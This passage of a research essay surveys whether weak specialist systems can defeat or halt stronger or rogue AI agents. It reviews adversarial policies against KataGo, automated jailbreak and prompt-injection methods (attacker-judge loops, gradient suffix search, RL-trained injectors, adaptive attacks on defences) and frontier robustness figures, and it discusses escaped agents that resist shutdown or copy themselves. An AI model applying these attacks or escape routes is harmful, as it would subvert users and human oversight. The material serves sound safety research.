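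Defenders must also cover every route to disaster. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that an AI could defeat the whole defence by winning in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. If there are five such domains and the defences in each have an independent 99% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is about 5%.

Prevention counts as a layer too. Bengio gives a rough formula for the risk of catastrophe, in which *A* is the probability that people learn to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years. *B* and *C* are the probabilities that, if so, someone gives such a system a catastrophic goal or makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the probability that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. The risk is

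*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

With invented values of 0.5 for *A*, 0.2 for each of *B* and *C*, and 0.8 for *D*, the risk is 3.6%. A specialist that raised *D* to 0.9 would halve that risk, and so would a policy that halved the chance of anyone creating a rogue system.

### Questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree about facts that researchers can at least partly test.

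1. Can a much weaker specialist reliably beat a much stronger opponent, and does it keep winning after the opponent's developers try to fix the weakness? LeCun's view requires both.
2. Do attacks on language models become harder as the models improve? If they do, a specialist may need to be nearly as capable as its target.
3. Can a defender make an agent stop by placing text where it will read it? The signal would have to halt harmful agents without also stopping legitimate ones.
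4. Can decoys trap an agent or waste its time when the defender does not know which model it is? Success here would make the intermediate view's first condition less important.
5. Are specialised tools still better than general models at finding and exploiting security flaws? If general models have caught up, LeCun's claim that specialised machines always win is wrong in the field where a fight between AI systems would probably take place.
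6. How well do agents resist shutdown, adapt to attacks and copy themselves? Russell's argument gives them a reason to do these things, but the danger depends on how well they can do them.
7. Can people release a program to hunt down another program across many computers without losing control of it or causing serious damage?

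## How weak Go programs beat superhuman ones

The board game Go is the clearest known case of a weak specialist beating a much stronger opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained small programs that won nearly every game against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs lose to human amateurs. Stuart Russell, who had argued against LeCun in 2019, was a co-author.

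### How KataGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass.

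KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, uses a neural network whose two main outputs are a policy, which identifies promising moves, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The policy and value guide the search towards the most useful continuations. Each step of the search is called a "visit", so the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before it moves.

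Without any search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

KataGo learned by playing a huge number of games against itself. Training moved its policy towards the moves its search had preferred and its value estimates towards the games' actual results. This took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip.

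Self-play can leave weaknesses in a Go program, even though the program always faces an opponent as good as itself, because it trains only on the positions that its own style of play produces. Johanson and Bowling met the same problem in poker. Idealised versions of self-play do converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies, which are strategies learned against one fixed opponent that win by provoking it into mistakes. Their attacker had gray-box access to KataGo's network, but during a game it could only place stones or pass.

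The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself as in ordinary self-play. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The second change is to the adversary's search. A program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself, which would be a mistake against a very different player. So when the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's own network to choose the reply. The adversary can then find sequences of moves that depend on errors KataGo will actually make.

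The version of this prediction that takes the least compute leaves out KataGo's own search. The researchers could simulate that search too, but doing so multiplied the compute by the number of visits KataGo used. The version without it was good enough for their main results.

Finally, the adversary faces progressively harder opponents. It starts with random weights, so it would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo and have few wins to learn from. A similar problem seems to be why the chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained failed. Wang and colleagues began with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. They then made the victim search more. The adversary's network also learned to predict details such as who would control each point at the end, so it could learn from lost games too.

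### The passing trick

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. It claimed one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the much larger area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones were doomed and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the stones stay on the board, and an area that contains enemy stones may earn its owner nothing. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points.

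The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 V100 days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute.

This success was narrow because the trick relied on a scoring rule, and even a little search by KataGo made it less reliable. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games when it fully simulated KataGo's search and 15% when it used the prediction that took less compute.

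The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was otherwise about as strong as before.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to build a large ring around it. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't detect the danger in time.

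This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, the patched KataGo lost 95.7% of games and the original lost 97.3%. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more visits did not help.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only slowly. The adversary won 82% of games when the original KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers played only 50 games at each setting, so the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

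Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at roughly 14% of KataGo's training compute. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues re-estimated KataGo's training compute and lowered the figure to 10%. By either estimate, the adversary won with far less training compute than KataGo, whereas LeCun had assumed that both systems would have equal resources.

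For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. With so little warning, a target could not shift its effort to defence in time.

### People and other programs

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. This shows that the adversary did not win by becoming a better Go player. It also means the adversary is useless for almost anything except beating KataGo and similar programs, which would be reassuring in a specialist built to destroy a dangerous AI.

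People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

A recent match shows how large that advantage is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game, which he won through a calm contest for territory. KataGo had changed since Pelrine's games, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, Pelrine could win after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start,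 while Shin lost a game despite starting two stones ahead.

The attack also works on other Go programs, though the trained adversary does not transfer well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. It often predicted their replies wrongly because it was still modeling them with KataGo's network. People did better because they understood the idea and could adapt it. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

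A defender who found a weakness in one AI system might therefore be able to exploit it in another that they could not study directly. But in Go, making the attack transfer reliably took a person's general intelligence.

### Why KataGo misses the danger

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later defences, KataGo's developer explained that rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough. Cyclic positions also vary vastly, for example in the size of the ring, its eyes and its liberties. He expects any one adversary to find one or two flaws and exploit them "without discovering the numerous others". If he is right, fixing the flaws one adversary finds will leave many more for the next to exploit.

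Researchers only partly understand what goes wrong inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. One unconfirmed hypothesis, from a comment on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, is that the network passes a partial count of eyes around the ring and counts the same eye several times. It would then treat the group as permanently safe, which would explain KataGo's confidence.

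### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. Using a slightly different cyclic attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

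Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing mistakes an ordinary player could avoid, and that nobody could beat reliably with a small amount of training. They had reason to expect success because Go has simple rules, its programs are far better than humans, and people can easily teach a novice to stop the cyclic attack.

The first defence, which KataGo already used, was to train on hand-made positions. Researchers tested versions of KataGo that had trained this way for longer. Against the version from December 2023, one new adversary found the "gift attack", which does not involve rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo plays as if it could then capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the move. The adversary uses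 the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost.

In his comment, KataGo's developer described the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The repetition rule almost never affects which move is best, and the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. Search can correct such a short mistake more easily than it can correct a misjudged ring.

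Another adversary still beat the December 2023 version with the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data, but the researchers then trained a new cyclic adversary that won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

The second defence used nine rounds of attack and defence instead of a fixed set of positions. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general ability.

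Each new KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time with 256 visits per move, and usually beat the earlier ones too. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the final KataGo's training compute and won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. They named this adversary after "atari", the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move.

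Another adversary passed during its first few moves and then used a cyclic attack. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, explains that one of KataGo's default settings prevented KataGo from passing in reply, which would have won the game at once. Changing that setting defeats the attack. Some weaknesses that survive many rounds of training are therefore easy to fix once identified.

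The extra training made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of games against the final one, even though the final one had received more training in total.

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. This might make a large ring of stones hard to recognise as a single object. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, but even with twice as many visits it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Convolution was therefore not the main cause. The researchers think self-play is a more likely one, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

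The table gives the results of the new attacks. Training compute includes the cost of any earlier adversary from which the new one started.

| Target | New attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
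| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary (cyclic) | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari (cyclic) | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling (cyclic) | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The adversary that attacked the vision transformer took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer did, although most of that compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. The result shows that a different architecture can have the same weakness, but it doesn't show that an attacker with little compute could have found it.

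The defences made KataGo harder to beat. None of the new adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the two attacks on the nine-round program that took the least compute almost stopped working at that level. But Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage, because they could always train another adversary that won a large share of games at some superhuman level of search.

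### Newer Go programs

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) obtained a more encouraging result by combining convolution and transformer layers in one network. They ran 30 games against the original cyclic adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.4% of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.9% against the combined network.

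However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's early defence had also stopped the original adversary, but further training of that adversary soon overcame the defence. Ju and colleagues also trained their networks on human games instead of self-play, so the experiment does not show how well a mixed network trained like KataGo would resist attack.

In 2026 KataGo adopted a transformer-based design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, says that the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer errors in complicated fights, but it gives no results against adversaries. Better play in ordinary fights might help with rings, but KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness. Testing whether the 2026 network is any safer would require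 training a new adversary against it.

### How far the result carries

The Go experiments show that a system can be far better than any human at a task and still have a flaw that a much weaker opponent can exploit. They also show that the flaw can remain after several serious attempts to remove it. Both findings support LeCun. But KataGo is itself a specialist, and it lost to a program that was even more specialised, so the experiments don't test LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones.

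The adversary also trained under ideal conditions. It could play as many games as its computing budget allowed against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and losing did no harm. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, which showed whether its methods were working. A developer practicing against a saved copy of an escaped agent would also need a realistic simulation of the agent's surroundings and a reliable way to tell whether an attack had stopped it.

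The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during the attack as well as during training, and it did much worse against programs whose networks it did not have. The same difficulty would arise with an escaped agent that had retrained itself or a rogue agent from an unknown developer, because its current network would not be available.

The rules of Go also kept KataGo exposed to the attack. It had to respond to each of the adversary's moves and could not leave, ask for help or disconnect its opponent. A rogue agent could do all three if it recognised the threat.

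A general agent could also learn from a defeat. KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so the same attack works again. A human novice can avoid the cyclic attack after a short explanation, and an agent that can read might be able to do the same. KataGo cannot use such an explanation, so its developer had to train it on large numbers of examples. A general agent may therefore be able to fix some weaknesses much faster than KataGo could, provided it finds out about them.

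More thinking time would help the target too, but the benefit varied widely between experiments. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to ten million visits, a more than 2,400-fold increase, reduced the original attack's success only from 97% to 72%. Raising it from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the atari adversary's success from 81% to 4%. A defender who tested a specialist only against a target with little time to think could therefore badly overestimate the specialist. In a real attack, however, the target might not have time to think for longer.

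Even the best of these success rates would be worrying in an emergency device, because an attack that works 95.7% of the time still fails about once in 23 uses. At a 72% success rate, it fails more than a quarter of the time.

If both sides can keep adapting, the result may depend on which side adapts last. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little compute, and over their nine rounds, training the attacker took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. An attacker that adapts last could still win, but if its first attack failed, the agent might adapt before the next one.

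Finally, the adversary beat KataGo without shutting it down. KataGo kept playing legal moves until the game ended, and could then play again at full strength. Making an agent fail at its task in this way is closer to degrading it than to stopping it. A rogue agent that made a similar blunder might lose some money or a stolen password and keep operating.

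## Whether attacks on language models keep working as targets improve

Most general agents run on language models, and developers replace those models every few months. A specialist that defeats one model would soon be obsolete if each new model were much harder to attack. Most of the evidence on whether newer models are harder to attack comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections. Both show how much control an outsider can gain over a model by choosing what it reads, though neither is the same as halting an agent.

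### How a program searches for a jailbreak

The usual automated method gives language models three roles. The attacker writes a prompt meant to get a harmful answer out of the target. The judge reads the reply and scores how fully the target complied. The attacker uses the reply and the score to revise the prompt, then tries again. Some versions revise one prompt repeatedly, some branch into several revisions at each step, and others spread the request over several turns of conversation. The prompts are in ordinary language, and the attacker only needs to send the target messages and read its replies.

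Gradient-based search uses the target's weights instead. The program adds a short string of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to a harmful request. It calculates which substitutions in the string would make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, tests a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. The final string usually looks unnatural, so human attackers rarely think of anything like it.

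This kind of search works very well on image classifiers, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unreliable on language models. A program can change a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a token entirely, and a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A developer that still had an escaped agent's weights might therefore gain less from seeing inside the model than from unlimited practice at attacking it.

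### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were open models that the researchers had first trained on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would not refuse to take part. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to obtain 50 harmful answers from each target, with up to 25 attempts at each answer. The success rate for a pair was the share of the 50 answers that the attacker obtained with its best method.

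The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success at jailbreaking targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success fell gradually as the target's score rose toward about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly above it.

To measure the capability gap, Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score *p*, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

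logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 95% to 97% counts for more than one from 50% to 52%. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*),

and the attack success rate (ASR) follows

logit(ASR) = *k* × δ + *b*.

The median fit across the targets, leaving out a few that fitted badly, has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

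Suppose the attacker scores 50% on the exam and the target scores 80%. Their log-odds are 0 and 1.39, so δ = −1.39. The formula gives 1.73 × (−1.39) − 0.79 = −3.19, which corresponds to a success rate of about 4%. If the two models swapped roles, the rate would be about 83%. When the models are equally capable, δ = 0 and the success rate is 31%.

On this curve, a specialist with little general ability has almost no chance against a strong target, and an attacker that only matches its target is far from reliable. To obtain 95% of the harmful answers from a target that scores 80%, an attacker would need to score about 97%. The researchers also use the fit to forecast how well people will do as attackers, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. Against a future model that scores 95%, the human's forecast success rate is about 11%.

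Four early Llama models from Meta did not fit the trend and were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training was the reason, since the Llama 2 models sometimes refused even harmless requests and the first Llama 3 model seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend.

Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, puts much more weight on safety work of this kind. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that most of the improvement in robustness has come from companies' deliberate investment rather than from greater intelligence. In a competition that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models that did better on a science exam were only modestly harder to attack.

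Both explanations could be partly right, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work. The difference matters for a rogue agent because some of the investment that Davies describes pays for classifiers, separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and flag harmful ones. An agent that escaped with only its weights would leave those classifiers behind, so it might be easier to attack than the product its developer sells.

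An exam score is also a poor measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do much better than their curve predicts. They also noted that, as of 2025, attackers trained against one target often did badly against newer ones.

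### A small model trained to attack

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a specialist of this kind, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters, to write prompt injections that would make an agent carry out an attacker's task. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when an injection worked and 0 when it failed.

This training has a cold-start problem. The attacker learns by comparing several attempts at the same test case, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If each of *K* attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures is

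1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

With eight attempts, for example, the chance is 57% when *s* is 10% but less than 1% when *s* is 0.1%. Against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the untrained attacker never succeeded, and training directly against them did not improve it.

Yin and colleagues solved this much as researchers had in Go, by training against progressively harder targets. The table shows results on 560 test cases in which an agent shops, manages code or handles daily tasks. The one-try figures are the share of all injections that worked, and the ten-try figures are the share of test cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

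| Targets used in training, in order | Luna, one try | Luna, ten tries | Terra, one try | Terra, ten tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the model under attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | – | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Each step had to be small enough for the attacker to succeed at least occasionally against the next target. GPT-4o-mini was too easy a target to prepare the attacker for Luna, and GPT-5-nano alone did not prepare it for Terra.

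After training, the attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% against Gemini-3.6-flash and 95.4% against a DeepSeek model. Its success rate against all three was zero before training. It transferred much better than Panfilov and colleagues had reason to expect in 2025.

The capability-gap curve cannot explain these results, because training took the attacker from always failing to often succeeding without making it generally more capable than its targets. The curve describes jailbreaks, and prompt injections may follow a different pattern. Even so, Yin and colleagues' attacker is the closest language-model equivalent of LeCun's specialist, and it supports his view that a narrow system can beat a much more capable one. But the attacker is unreliable, as fewer than one in five of its injections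 worked even against Terra, its final training target, and only 6.6% worked against Gemini-3.6-flash.

Other researchers have made trained attackers more flexible. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker with 8 billion parameters that can pursue a new goal described in plain language. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes one that keeps updating its weights during the attack, based on the target's replies. Such an attacker could in principle keep up with a changing agent, but only if the agent kept answering its failed attempts.

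### A large model trained to attack

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with far more compute, about as much as the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 products. The researchers started with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it against a varied group of defender models as those models learned to resist. GPT-Red is closer to LeCun's later AI police than to his original specialist.

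Specialised training still gave GPT-Red an advantage over GPT-5.5's general abilities. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could not test its attacks first, and better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

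GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the agent messages through the office chat system. It achieved all three of its aims: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item and offered it at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. Practising on a simulation can therefore produce an attack that works on the real system, at least when the simulation is good and the agent is not prepared for an attack.

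As with the poker programs, the team found that attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and got worse against others. That loss might be acceptable for a halting device with one known target.

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own defences, and it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. The successful attacks that human competitors had written in 2025 all failed when the researchers replayed them.

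Two months later, Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker succeeded 93.8% of the time within ten tries against GPT-5.6-Luna. The two results are not directly comparable, because the test cases differed and OpenAI let the model reason for longer before acting. But both results fit the pattern in Go, where a program trained against one adversary still lost to the next.

### When both sides spend more

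Attackers and defenders can both buy more compute, so the outcome depends partly on which side benefits more from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly with classifiers, language models adapted to sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The attackers added short strings of tokens that made a classifier choose the wrong category, and the defenders used adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks.

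Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times as large as another but was easier to fool. Adversarial training helped much more than size, and on several tasks five rounds of it cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

But attackers gained at every size when both sides doubled their compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much more compute the attacker needed to keep its success rate constant as the defender used more. In every case, the attacker's compute could grow more slowly than the defender's. Suppose, hypothetically, that the attacker needs 2^0.8 (about 1.74) times as much compute each time the defender doubles its own. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, while the attacker needs only 256 times as much.

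The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models also better resisted a slightly different attack, with the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end. If these trends continue, Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually require fewer resources than attack. However, models trained on strings at the end of the text did not reliably resist strings at the beginning, whatever their size. A specialist might therefore do best with a form of attack that its target has not been trained against.

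Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on one of the model families that Howe and colleagues used. The compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew in proportion to *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute for defensive training (10^0.6 ≈ 4). The compute used for the model's main training grows faster than this, so defence would take up a falling share of the total. Canale does not claim that this relationship holds for frontier models.

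Attacks differ widely in how much computation they need, which success rates don't show. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures jailbreaks in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The table shows the average number of operations, in trillions, that each type of attack needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. The targets were three sizes of the same open model, Qwen2.5.

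| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient-based search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Attacker model that revises its prompts | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Gradient-based search needed much more compute on larger models, though much of the increase comes from running the model itself. Each step of the search runs the target more than a hundred times, and the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. The other attacks still needed little compute. Templates, which wrap the request in a standard disguise, still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten steps.

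Later training can also make a model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. Attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. A version of another model, Qwen3-4B, with extra safety training resisted prompts in ordinary language better than the original on most measures, but gradient-based search succeeded on 67% of requests to it, compared with 36% for the original.

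All these attacks need very little computing time. Testing the gradient-based search on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request. However, the targets were small open models, and the researchers did not test whether the computing time needed rises in the same way for frontier systems.

### Defences that fail once the attacker adapts

The study by Nasr and colleagues, published in October 2025, is the strongest evidence that published defences give a false sense of security. The researchers designed or tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

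The original tests of these defences usually relied on a fixed list of old attacks. Two of the defences help an agent keep track of its user's instructions, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after any outside material. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

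A third defence extends a model's instructions with text optimised to block jailbreaks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat it on 98% of requests. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario where the fixed attacks had all failed.

The study's conditions favour attackers, who know how each defence works, have a large amount of compute, and in some tests can see the target's weights. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail at all and did not measure the effort required. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, a rogue agent with such a defence would be vulnerable, but a day might be too long for anyone trying to stop it.

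The attackers in these experiments adapted after the defence was complete. As in Go, they could lose that advantage if the target adapted last, for example if an agent added a new defence after escaping.

### Robustness of frontier models

Reported success rates for attacks on frontier models depend heavily on the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections worked 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent and every case equally difficult, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The shortfall suggests that some cases are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed many times gains little by trying again.

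How often attacks succeed depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered that final figure to 57.1%.

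Newer models have generally resisted attacks better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as cited by Digital Applied (2026), reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

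But progress has not been uniform. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and that its resistance to attacks on agents is broadly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But Simula argues in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the system card plays this down.

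Independent testers have also found that cheap automated attacks still work. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) used an attacker model that explored a branching tree of prompts. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 11.5% of requests, and Fable 5 to 6.1%. On requests that endangered children, adaptive search succeeded against Opus 4.8 27.6% of the time.

UK AISI measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests and stays effective over a long task. Davies compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about ten minutes for the first, because a publicly known attack still worked, and more than seven hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this a 40-fold difference in expert effort and says it applies only to certain types of malicious request.

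The protection covers only the subjects companies have chosen to defend. According to Davies, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological weapons but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

Reports from 2026 give similar times. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours in May to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the security company Penligent, the GPT-5.6 system card says AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, and some of these jailbreaks took only hours to develop. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

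These jailbreaks did not seem to make the model worse at its work, which matters to a defender who wants to take over an agent and give it new orders. Producing jailbreaks is also becoming easier to automate. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Breaking a model on demand

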